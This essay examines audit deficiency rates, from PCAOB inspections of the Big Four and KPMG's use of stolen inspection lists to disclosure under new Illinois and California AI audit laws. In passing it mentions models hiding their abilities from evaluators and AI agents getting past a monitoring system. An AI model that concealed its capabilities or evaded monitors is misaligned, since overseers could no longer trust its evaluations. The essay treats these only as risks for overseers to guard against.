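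Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of those 19 audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). These firms are used to setting materiality in financial audits, where errors can usually be added up in money. A missing explanation and a careless assessment of risks to children can't be measured in a common unit. That is a good reason for the Commission not to have set a single numerical threshold for every obligation, and a reason for auditors to state the threshold they used beside each conclusion.

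Without a shared threshold, an auditor and a regulator can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. In one early case, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reviewed the company's internal processes and concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission had accused X in preliminary charges of failing to provide that access. The auditor may have had too little evidence or a more lenient standard for compliance, or the charges may have been wrong. A reviewer would need to know FTI's threshold to tell these explanations apart.

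### Whether a number suits audits meant to prevent catastrophe

Some audits of frontier AI developers are meant to help prevent disasters, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon. Many people would find it strange for a programme to announce that it tolerates deficiencies in 10% of these audits.

An overseer that refuses to name a tolerable rate of deficiencies still has one, because it would act at some rates and not at lower ones. Publishing the rate lets outsiders object that it is too high. It also makes it harder for the overseer to back down under pressure from developers if, for example, the tolerance is 20% and the actual rate is 22%. Auditors are almost certain to miss a target of zero deficiencies, as with the FRC's 100% target, so nobody can tell from a miss when the regulator will step in.

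A deficient audit leads to disaster only if the model is dangerous and the developer's own safeguards fail. Aviation and medicine accept small, measured risks of terrible outcomes. An overseer that insisted on perfect audits might approve so few auditors that most models went unaudited.

The objections are serious, though. A rate counts every audit equally, whether it covered the least capable model or the most dangerous one. Weighing the expected harm would correct for this, but nobody knows how large it is. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, and the chance that an undetected deficient audit leads to one is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected harm per missed deficiency is then between $1 million and $1 billion. With the same review costs as before, the break-even rate could be anywhere from less than 0.004% to nearly 4%, so a tolerance chosen from that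 range would be little more than a guess.

Failures may also come all at once. If every auditor relies on the same test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the test doesn't work, the true deficiency rate could go from near zero to 100% with one new model. Years of results within the tolerance would have given no warning. Auditors might also treat the tolerance as an allowance and put less effort into the audits they thought reviewers were least likely to pick.

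These objections are strongest against using a tolerance as proof that models are safe. They are weaker against using one to decide when to investigate the auditors, which an overseer can do without accepting any individual deficient audit. The FRC considers whether further action is needed on every audit in its two lowest grades, however good the overall results are, according to its *Audit Quality Review*. An AI overseer could go further and require auditors to redo any deficient audit of a frontier developer before anyone relied on it. If the deficiency rate across all audits also exceeded the tolerance, the overseer would look for a shared cause in the auditors' methods or training.

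For a programme this small, the overseer should probably state its tolerance as a number of audits. With ten audits a year, tolerances of 10% and 19% amount to the same rule, since both allow at most one deficient audit.

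## Whether a falling rate means better audits

A deficiency rate can fall because auditors do better work, or because the overseer picks easier audits, reviews them less strictly or leaves findings out of its reports. Lawyers and accountants disagree about which explains the latest figures for the Big Four, the largest US audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rates for the Big Four and for all firms up to 2024 come from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025), and the 2025 rates come from Thomson Reuters. Compliance Week and Brasseur (2024) reported the EY and PwC rates for 2020 to 2022.

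| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| EY | 15% | 21% | 46% | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All inspected firms | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 39% | Not released |

Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 50 of 255 Big Four audits in 2024 and in 20 of 256 in 2025. At EY, the count fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64. The rate also fell at two smaller network firms, from 60% to 34% at BDO and from 48% to 33% at Grant Thornton. For all six firms together, the rate roughly halved, from 26% to 12.5%. That is a drop of about 13 percentage points, not 13% as the Center for Audit Quality states.

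The earlier rise is equally hard to explain. Either the Big Four's audits became about twice as likely to lack evidence between 2020 and 2022, or inspectors became stricter or chose harder audits to inspect.

### The sceptical argument

In a September 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, questions the 2025 results. He first rules out chance, putting the probability that random variation explains the improvement at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. He had an AI model do the calculations and checked them himself, but he doesn't show the working.

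He then compares the fall with the trend. If the Big Four's trend from 2022 had continued, their rate would have been 17% in 2025, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. Progress sped up, though one would expect it to slow as the rate approached zero.

He also notes that the regulator changed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff. The SEC's chief accountant said in December 2025 that a fresh look at inspections could "avoid unnecessary inspection findings", according to King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026). The law firm tells auditors that there has never been a better time to challenge findings. It advises audit firms and would profit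 from such challenges, but its memo shows how the profession sees the new leadership.

Finally, Kramer notes that the Big Four reports all had the same date a year earlier, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. He thinks new board members needing time to settle in can't explain the gaps, because they were ready to approve two of the reports in May. He suspects that some firms persuaded the Board to remove findings from the drafts, or persuaded the SEC to overturn them.

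He thinks intervention by the Board is the more likely of the two. When a firm asks the SEC to review a finding, the PCAOB normally publishes a version of the report with that finding blacked out, but it published no such versions of these reports. Firms do sometimes win these reviews. PCAOB (2026) announced that it had updated one firm's report after an SEC decision, and King & Spalding describes another report whose wording suggests that the firm got a finding permanently removed.

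Kramer acknowledges that the theory of whitewashed reports requires "piling one speculation on top of another", and that the unusual dates may have a more innocent explanation. But he considers it even more speculative to attribute the results entirely to huge improvements at all four firms at once.

### How unlikely the fall was

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check odds like these. Inspectors reviewed 128 EY audits over the two years and found 21 deficient. If someone dealt those 21 at random into two groups of 64, the chance that the 2025 group would get three or fewer is:

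[ C(64,0) × C(64,21) + C(64,1) × C(64,20) + C(64,2) × C(64,19) + C(64,3) × C(64,18) ] ÷ C(128,21)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k audits from n. The result is about 1 in 3,600, and the same test for the Big Four gives about 1 in 13,500. These are the chances of seeing such a large fall if nothing had changed, which differ from the chance that nothing changed. Still, Kramer is right that luck is a poor explanation for the fall.

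The EY figure exaggerates how surprising the result was. EY had the highest rate of the four firms in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so it had the most room to improve, and part of its high 2024 rate may have been bad luck. Correcting for having picked the most striking of four firms also multiplies the probability by about four, to roughly 1 in 900. EY doesn't stand out from the others in 2025 either. If its true rate had been the group's 8%, it would have had a one in four chance of three or fewer deficient audits.

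The comparison with the trend is much weaker evidence than the odds. Each year's rate comes from about 250 audits, so a line through two of them is very uncertain. Allowing for sampling error, a 2025 rate from about 2% to 25% is consistent with the line from 2023. For the line from 2022, the range is roughly 8% to 26%, and the actual rate is right at the edge of that range. There is also no particular reason to expect deficiency rates to follow a straight line.

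All these calculations assume that inspectors drew comparable audits in both years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) gives some support for this. In both years, inspectors picked 48 of EY's 64 audits by risk and 12 at random, the same mix as for Deloitte in 2025. They also checked similar parts of the files, covering revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and 42 in 2025, and inventory in 19 and then 20. The number of audits with revenue deficiencies fell from nine to one, and the number with inventory deficiencies fell from three to none. A switch to easier topics therefore can't explain much of the fall.

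Inspectors may still have chosen easier companies, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. Seventeen of EY's 18 deficient audits in 2024, and all three in 2025, had been chosen for inspection because of their risk. If inspectors had become worse at spotting risky audits, perhaps because experienced staff had left, the rate would have fallen without any change in EY's work. The 12 audits picked at random each year are too few to show whether this happened. Of the 16 inspected each year that were not chosen for risk, one was deficient in 2024 and none in 2025.

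### What EY already knew in October 2025

EY predicted its low rate long before the reports came out. In *Our commitment to audit quality*, published in October 2025, EY (2025) told investors that it expected a rate below 10%, or at most six deficient audits out of 64. It based the forecast on written comments that inspectors had already sent it. The forecast came before the PCAOB's new chair took office in February 2026.

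EY's forecast of a rate "below 10%" is probably the best evidence against Kramer's theory that late intervention explains most of the fall. If inspectors' comments pointed to six deficient audits and the final report contained three, the Board or the SEC could have removed three. But the number would already have fallen from 18 to six, which is 12 of the total drop of 15, and a fall that large has only about a 1 in 170 chance of happening by luck. EY may also have left itself some room for error in its forecast.

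The other firms' results support the same conclusion. Ho reports that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in September 2025 that preliminary rates for the six network firms were lower than in 2024. At Deloitte and KPMG, the two firms whose reports are dated May, the combined number of deficient audits fell by half, from 22 of 127 to 11 of 128. At EY and PwC, whose reports came later, it fell from 28 of 128 to nine of 128. Late changes may have contributed to that steeper fall, but the fall was also large at the firms whose reports were not delayed.

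The forecast doesn't rule out pressure on the inspectors, who did their 2025 work while politicians were debating whether to abolish the PCAOB and may have written fewer comments as a result. But the three EY audits that remained in Part I.A show no obvious sign that inspectors had raised their threshold for reporting a deficiency. In one, EY relied on what managers told it about their plans for reinvesting foreign earnings. In another, it did not check how the client's staff reviewed the budgets behind customer discounts. These are fairly ordinary failings of a kind that inspectors had criticised before, and none of the three audits had an incorrect opinion.

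PwC's rate also fell steeply in one year, from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020. That fall was bigger than EY's and came well before the latest changes at the PCAOB, but the rate was back up to 18% by 2023. This history makes Kramer's suspicion less compelling, but it is also a reason to wait a few years before crediting EY with a lasting improvement.

### EY's explanation

EY attributes its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CFO Dive reports that EY standardised its audit process, removed unnecessary steps, concentrated on the main risks, and spent more on training and pay. Its US audit practice grew from 11,270 full-time-equivalent professionals in fiscal 2023 to 13,804 in fiscal 2025, though some of that increase may come from moving IT specialists into the practice. Average training time fell from 98 hours to 84, which EY says is because the earlier years included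 extra courses.

The $1 billion covers spending planned through mid-2027. Inspectors in 2025 mostly reviewed audits of 2024 accounts, which EY did less than halfway through the plan. An EY executive told CFO Dive that the firm's newer generative AI tools came too late to affect the result. EY's earlier changes to its methods and staffing are more plausible causes than the full $1 billion.

EY also had a net loss of 101 public-company clients between January 2023 and June 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by Elam (2025) in *EY's AuditClean Up*. Over the same period, Deloitte had a net gain of 61, KPMG 43 and PwC nine. An EY executive said the firm had deliberately reduced its client list to speed up improvements.

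With more staff and fewer clients, EY can give each audit more attention, which would improve its audits. But if EY dropped the companies that were hardest to audit, its deficiency rate would fall even without any change in how it audited the rest. Investors in the dropped companies would benefit only if the new auditors did better work. Client losses probably don't explain most of the fall in the Big Four's combined rate, because the other three firms gained clients and their rates fell too.

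### Records that would settle it

The table lists what some of the records would show under each of three explanations. The re-reading in the last row would require a new study.

| Record | If audits improved | If the Board or the SEC removed findings | If inspectors became lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' comment forms for 2025 | Few serious faults | Many more serious faults than in the final reports | Few serious faults |
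| Draft reports and firms' objections | Little difference from the final reports | Findings disappear after firms object | Little difference from the final reports |
| Re-reading of files from 2024 and 2025 by reviewers who don't know the results | Far fewer faults in 2025 | Similar numbers of faults in both years | Similar numbers of faults in both years |

The comment forms and drafts would show whether anyone removed findings late in the process, but not whether inspectors missed or ignored faults. To check that, the same reviewers would have to reread the inspected audits from both years and apply the same threshold to each. If they also read some randomly chosen audits that the PCAOB never inspected, they could check whether inspectors had picked easier companies in 2025.

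These records are confidential by law, and when the Board drops a point from a draft report, it routinely agrees to keep the firm's comments on that point private. But Kramer notes that audit firms may share the information with their clients' audit committees. He suggests that committees ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and request the comment forms for any finding the Board dropped.

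He thinks Congress could ask for more, including how each board member voted on changes and whether former EY staff took part. The PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Their past employment isn't evidence that they helped the firm. If they stepped aside from decisions about EY, the regulators could easily say so, which would remove one reason for suspicion.

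The PCAOB's new leaders plan to focus inspections more on each firm's system of quality control and less on deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today. If the deficiency rate changes again after that, it will be even harder to tell how much of the change comes from the auditors.

### How KPMG cheated on its inspections

No one has shown that a firm manipulated the 2025 results, but KPMG manipulated an earlier round. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

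In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Sweet brought confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015 and the criteria for choosing them. KPMG had already locked nearly all the audit files by then, so the list was of limited use. Senior partners still used it to prepare audit teams for inspectors' questions, and Sweet told a consultant KPMG had hired to predict future inspections what he knew about the selection criteria.

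In March 2016 a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients on that year's inspection list. This time KPMG could act on the information, because although it had already issued its audit reports, auditors at the time had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble their final files. Senior staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the reason for the review, one partner told the teams on all 35 bank audits in a monitoring programme that it was routine.

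KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance. They singled out two of the doctored files as examples of especially good work. One of the partners worried that if KPMG couldn't get the list again, deficiencies might return and be hard to explain.

After KPMG reported the scheme, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits to replace the compromised ones, and six had deficiencies in auditing the loan allowance. This gave a regulator a rare chance to compare files that a firm had prepared for inspection with files that it hadn't, and the difference was large. The ten banks may have differed from the original ones, which could explain part of the difference.

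The scheme ended in 2017. The same PCAOB employee had supplied a list of 47 planned inspections while the audits were still under way, and a KPMG partner became suspicious when she was warned that her audit was on it. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022). He neither admitted nor denied its findings.

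According to King & Spalding, prosecutors later conceded that a ruling in another case undermined their criminal case against two of the defendants, because the court had held that confidential regulatory information of this kind was not "property" under the fraud laws. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that a judge also threw out the convictions of four others. These outcomes don't change the facts that KPMG admitted to the SEC.

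An overseer can prevent this kind of cheating by choosing which audits to inspect only after auditors have locked their files. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report. Other signs of quality can also be manipulated. The SEC found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to training exams, and that some had lowered the pass mark so they could pass with less than 25% of answers correct. Anyone who used the exam results to check KPMG's inspection results would have been misled by both.

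### Whether findings track other signs of quality

Restatements, in which a company corrects serious errors in its published accounts, are an alternative measure that doesn't depend on how inspectors judge an audit file. Of the companies and investment funds that EY audited, 14 restated their annual accounts in fiscal 2023, 15 in 2024 and seven in 2025. This fits EY's claim that its audits improved, but the numbers are small. If nothing had changed between 2024 and 2025, including the number of clients, seven or fewer of the two years' 22 restatements would fall in 2025 by chance about one time in 15.

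Restatements also lag behind audits, sometimes by years. They correct accounts that an auditor has already approved, so the seven in fiscal 2025 are weak evidence about the audits that inspectors reviewed that year. Errors in the 2024 accounts may still be found. If restatements by Big Four clients stay low over the next few years, the improvement will be more convincing.

Part I.A findings sometimes lead to the discovery of wrong opinions. EY had 40 audits in Part I.A in 2023 and 2024 combined. In four of them, EY revised its report on the client's financial controls in connection with the inspection, and in one of those four the client also restated its accounts. That is far more than EY's overall restatement rate of about 0.5% would suggest, but the comparison isn't fair, because an inspection can itself uncover an error that might otherwise never be found.

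The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, emphasises that deficiencies rarely lead to restatements. In 2025, only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six network firms led to one. The Center argues that inspection findings show how well firms comply with standards and are not a complete measure of their performance. That is reasonable, but it also means that a 5% deficiency rate doesn't prove that EY's audits are excellent, any more than a 28% rate proves that they were poor.

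It is harder to tell whether publishing findings makes audits better. After a published rate of 46% in 2022, EY adopted new methods, added staff and shortened its client list. After a rate of 46% in 2013, KPMG started a legitimate programme to monitor its bank audits, but the inspection lists were also stolen. Firms clearly care about the published rate, but better auditing is only one of several ways to lower it.

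These cases can't separate the effect of publication from the effect of inspection, because inspectors privately tell firms about their faults before anyone else sees them. Private criticism from the SEC also put pressure on KPMG shortly before it used the 2016 list. Brokerage audits offer a rough comparison, because the PCAOB doesn't publish reports on individual firms for them. Their deficiency rate also fell in 2025, so rates can fall without the threat of a bad public report. The fall was proportionally much smaller than at the six network firms, but publication may not explain the difference, because the auditors, clients and counting rules also differ.

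## What AI audit laws and proposals would make public

People can argue about EY's results because the PCAOB publishes how many audits it inspected and how many were deficient. Illinois and California passed AI audit laws in 2026, but neither state seems to require anyone to publish those numbers for AI audits.

The table compares three of these laws with the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. The California entries follow the enacted texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Illinois entry relies partly on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill as both houses passed it.

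| Law or proposal | Who gets audited | Who checks the auditor | What becomes public | Enough for a deficiency rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The bill summary names no one | Audit results, with some information withheld | No |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who has an audit of controls needed to comply with state law | A state agency, after a complaint | A register of auditors | No |
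| California SB 813 | No one has to be | The same agency, when it designates or removes an auditor | The criteria for designation | No |
| "Auditor of auditors" | Frontier developers | An independent non-profit | Summaries of audits and analysis of their quality | Yes, if the overseer publishes its counts |

### Illinois

Illinois comes closest to producing a complete list of audits. Every large frontier developer must have an audit each year, and must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, so the state should know how many audits to expect. Nobody knows how many to expect for New York's hiring tools.

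The law also sets requirements for publishing audit results. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will run the reporting channels, issue guidance and prepare annual reports, in consultation with the Attorney General. The summary does not assign anyone to re-examine auditors' files. If the agency reported how many developers had material deviations, that count would not show how many audits were deficient.

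Outsiders could try to review the audits, as Gerchick and colleagues did with hiring audits. But they often couldn't tell whether evidence was missing or withheld, and they may not be able to request the rest because the law exempts some information from the state's Freedom of Information Act. They would wrongly flag some sound audits and miss some deficient ones, so their count of deficient audits could be too high or too low.

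### California

California's governor signed both AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a frontier developer followed its published safety framework would probably count, because state law already requires developers to comply with those frameworks. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not count if no state law depends on the result.

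The public register will list the laws that each auditor works under, its certifications and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claim that the auditor's methods are accurate, reliable or valid, although the auditor may black out trade secrets. The register won't show how many audits each auditor has done. The audited company receives the audit report, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

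The report would be useful to a reviewer because it must give the audit's scope, its results and the documentation needed to show the basis for them. It must also describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep all this for at least ten years, so a reviewer in 2038 could still check an audit from 2029. The Act also requires auditors to suggest fixes, where appropriate, for each "deficiency" they identify, but there the word means a fault in the company's controls.

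The auditor must sign a statement that the audit met the Act's requirements. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. California's requirement may be weaker because the Act allows an "AI auditor" to be a company, so perhaps no individual has to sign.

The agency can investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, and it can obtain the information it reasonably needs. The auditor must not stop its employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. When the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead and sends the agency its findings.

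Complaints are a good way to find bad audits, but like tip-offs, they can't be used to calculate a deficiency rate, because many of the audits that drew no complaint would have been read only by the auditor and a satisfied client.

SB 813 creates an optional higher status for AI auditors. By 1 January 2028 the agency must set criteria for designating them as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, though no developer has to hire one. Each designated organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and describes changes to its application, governance and funding. It doesn't have to report how many audits it did or what it found, so even a full set of these reports wouldn't be enough to calculate a deficiency rate. The first reports are due no sooner than 12 months after designation,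 so they probably won't appear before 2029.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organisations. It has to consider failures to follow appropriate standards, poor documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports, but the Act does not specify how it would discover them. The agency could include random reviews of audit files in its procedures, which is probably the most direct way to obtain a deficiency rate in California. Auditors might dispute its power to demand their files when no one has complained.

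Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given reviewers more to check audits against. One set up a state commission to write standards for AI audits, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers later removed the commission. The agency will instead consider existing standards when it sets its criteria. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" only where suitable ones exist. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough.

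The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and even less specific. As Desai complained, it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, so two people counting the audits done under it could reach different totals.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that the overseer be a non-profit, with a government giving final approval to its standards. It would accredit auditors, check their work, withdraw accreditation from those that fail, and publish analysis of the market. In serious cases it could fine auditors or refer them for enforcement. Brundage and colleagues prefer a non-profit partly because of pay, since the overseer would compete with a lucrative industry for specialists. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and its money would come from several sources, to keep AI companies and auditors from capturing it.

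They expect such a body to take time to set up. In the meantime, they want independent watchdogs to report publicly at least every quarter. The watchdogs would measure how much auditing capacity exists, whether audit reports contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, how often auditors agree, and whether assessments meet a standard called AEF-1.

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its full title, as cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. A watchdog using the standard would check whether an assessment discloses who conducted it, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has adopted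 it. To meet the requirement for sufficient access, SecureBio tests unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy.

These conditions make an evaluation easier to review, but an evaluation can meet them and still reach an unsound conclusion. The share of assessments that meet AEF-1 would measure independence and openness, more like the PCAOB's Part I.B and Part I.C findings than its Part I.A rate.

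Even that share is hard to calculate from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used public documents to apply AEF-1 to evaluation projects in Africa and to international joint tests. The contracts were not public, so the researchers had to infer access and independence from indirect evidence. They could not tell whether something the documents didn't mention was absent or just unreported. Three of the researchers settled each judgement by consensus and did not report how often they had disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on who made the judgements.

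Brundage and colleagues define agreement as whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An overseer would also need to measure, separately, whether reviewers agree that a finished audit was deficient. If two competent auditors read the same logs and disagree about whether a safeguard works, the criteria probably leave room for judgement, and a reviewer should be slower to call either audit deficient.

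They also suggest re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the audit with equivalent access. This would test much more than rescoring a model's saved answers, because the second auditor could discover that the first had asked the wrong questions. But the developer would have to open its systems twice and preserve the version of the model that the first auditor saw. If the overseer repeated two out of ten audits a year, chosen at random, it would have too few results to estimate a deficiency rate. Each audit would still have a one in five chance of being repeated, which might be enough to discourage careless work.

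Brundage and colleagues do not specify which figures the overseer should publish. They want research into measures of audit quality that are hard to game, because people judged by a measure tend to improve the measure rather than the thing it stands for. KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists suggests that deficiency rates can be gamed too.

### Whether a market of auditors can work

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that private auditors competing for clients will put speed and low cost ahead of safety. He was responding to a plan from the non-profit Fathom, not to the proposal for an auditor of auditors. Under Fathom's plan, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses verification organisations, and developers that choose to take part get some protection from lawsuits.

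His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

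In many markets, customers oppose lax inspection. Someone buying a building, for example, wants strict fire codes because the building might burn down with their property in it. Scholl doubts that AI customers will object as strongly, since much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. Some might even prefer a developer with a lenient auditor because they expect that developer to spend more of its effort on features.

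This objection applies less to SB 813 than to Fathom's plan. An early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified, but lawmakers removed that presumption, according to CalMatters. An audit is still relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, so developers have some reason to want a favourable one. The Act also bans fees that depend on the audit's result. That ban doesn't address Scholl's main point, because an auditor paid a fixed fee this year still wants the developer to hire it again next year.

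A published deficiency rate could expose lax auditors long before a disaster did, but a developer that wanted an easy audit could also use it to find one. Publishing the rate discourages lax auditing only if someone acts on it, for example by withdrawing accreditation from auditors whose work is repeatedly deficient.

Assigning auditors to developers at random would end developers' shopping for auditors. Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verification organisations innovate. For audits meant to prevent catastrophes, that trade-off seems worthwhile, since competition for clients causes the problem. The practical difficulty is that there may be only two or three organisations qualified to do a particular audit.

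### Who controls publication

A developer that can block publication can change the published deficiency rate without affecting the quality of any audit. In a hypothetical example, auditors complete 20 audits, and four are deficient because the auditors were too ready to reach a favourable conclusion. Developers then block five other reports, all sound but critical. Four of the 15 published audits are deficient, so the rate rises from 20% to 27%. If the five blocked reports had included the four deficient ones, the rate would have fallen to zero. An overseer should therefore count audits when they begin, so that the total includes unpublished ones.

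The terms evaluators work under currently vary widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). For an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The investigators explained how significant the redactions were.

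*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses a compromise in which the evaluator has editorial control. The developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and may redact only narrowly defined kinds of information. Brundage and colleagues would instead let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. Control by the evaluator seems safer, because if an auditor refuses to attest to a company's summary that it thinks is misleading, the public might get no summary at all.

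Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. For example, a full account of how AI agents got past a monitoring system could help other people defeat it. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that a brief summary does not let outsiders assess the evidence behind a conclusion, and that releasing more could prolong negotiations and delay publication. An overseer could avoid much of this conflict by reading the whole file in confidence and telling the public how many conclusions lacked support, without publishing the sensitive evidence.

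### Named auditors or a pooled rate

The overseer could publish one deficiency rate for all auditors or a separate rate for each. A pooled rate doesn't show which auditors are careless. Naming auditors helps developers, insurers and governments avoid the bad ones, and it puts pressure on each auditor to improve.

Publishing deficiency rates by auditor name could mislead readers, because each AI auditor may do very few audits. Suppose two auditors each have a true deficiency rate of 20% and do five audits a year, and reviewers check every audit without making mistakes. The auditors' published rates would differ in about 68% of years, and the gap would be 40 percentage points or more in about 22% of years. Readers would mistake these chance differences for differences in quality. To have an 80% chance of telling an auditor with a true rate of 10% from one with 30%, the overseer would need about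 60 reviews of each, which would take 12 years at five a year.

Pooling doesn't guarantee confidentiality, however. If two firms do all the audits and the overseer reports one deficient audit, the firm with a clean record knows the other was responsible. Naming the auditor may also identify the developer, because some developers announce their auditors, as OpenAI did with its four assessors.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish one pooled rate for all auditors every year, with a short account of each deficient audit that names the auditor. A percentage means little without many cases, but readers can judge from a single account whether an auditor who read two weeks of logs had enough evidence. Developers could ask for the same narrow redactions in these accounts as in the audit report. Rates for individual auditors could follow once the overseer had enough reviews of each one, perhaps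 by combining several years.

Some patterns would justify action sooner. If one auditor did five of the ten audits in a year, including all three deficient ones, the probability of all three being that auditor's by chance would be about 8%. That is too high to prove that the auditor is worse than the others, but the pattern is a good reason to check more of its files.

### A model disclosure

ISED wants evaluators to share enough information for readers to interpret a result accurately and assess its quality and limits. An overseer that publishes a deficiency rate should do the same. The table shows what the fictional overseer might publish after reviewing 20 of its 40 high-risk audits and 20 of its 160 ordinary ones.

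| Item | What the fictional overseer publishes | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All 200 audits that auditors completed this year, whether or not anyone published them | The rate covers every AI evaluation, or only the audits that developers chose to publish |
| Selection probabilities | Random selection within each group: one in two for high-risk audits, one in eight for ordinary ones | The raw rate of 20% (8 of 40) applies to all 200 audits |
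| Number reviewed | 40 audits, with the parts of each file that reviewers read | The rate is as precise as one from 400 audits, or reviewers checked everything |
| Severity rule | The evidence did not support a main conclusion when the auditor issued it | Every deficient audit concerned a dangerous model, or slips in the records counted |
| Findings before and after appeal | Ten deficient audits before (seven high-risk, three ordinary) and eight after (six and two) | Audits got better, when auditors only won more appeals |
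| Reviewer agreement | Two reviewers read 20 of the audits separately and agreed on 18 (kappa 0.69) | Any reviewer would have reached the same decisions |
| Weighted rate with interval | 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 24% | A change of a few points from last year must be real |
| Repairs made | Auditors did the missing work for six of the eight: five conclusions stood and one changed. Two repairs are outstanding | Every deficient audit reached a wrong conclusion, or the problems are all fixed |

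The two successful appeals lowered the weighted rate from 19% to 14%. Four of those five points came from the one ordinary audit, because each ordinary audit reviewed carries four times the weight of a high-risk one. The overseer should also explain why it withdrew each finding, since the auditor may have produced evidence that reviewers had overlooked, which shows that the audit was sound, or persuaded the overseer to accept less evidence, which changes the severity rule. Publishing figures like these for EY would have addressed much of the suspicion about its 2025 results.

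The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, which is one reason to publish their agreement next to it. A kappa of 0.69 is fairly good, but the two reviewers disagreed about two audits. If those were ordinary audits, reversing both decisions could move the weighted rate by up to eight points.

If an auditor later does the missing work, the overseer should publish that separately and leave the deficiency rate unchanged, because people relied on the unsupported conclusion until then.
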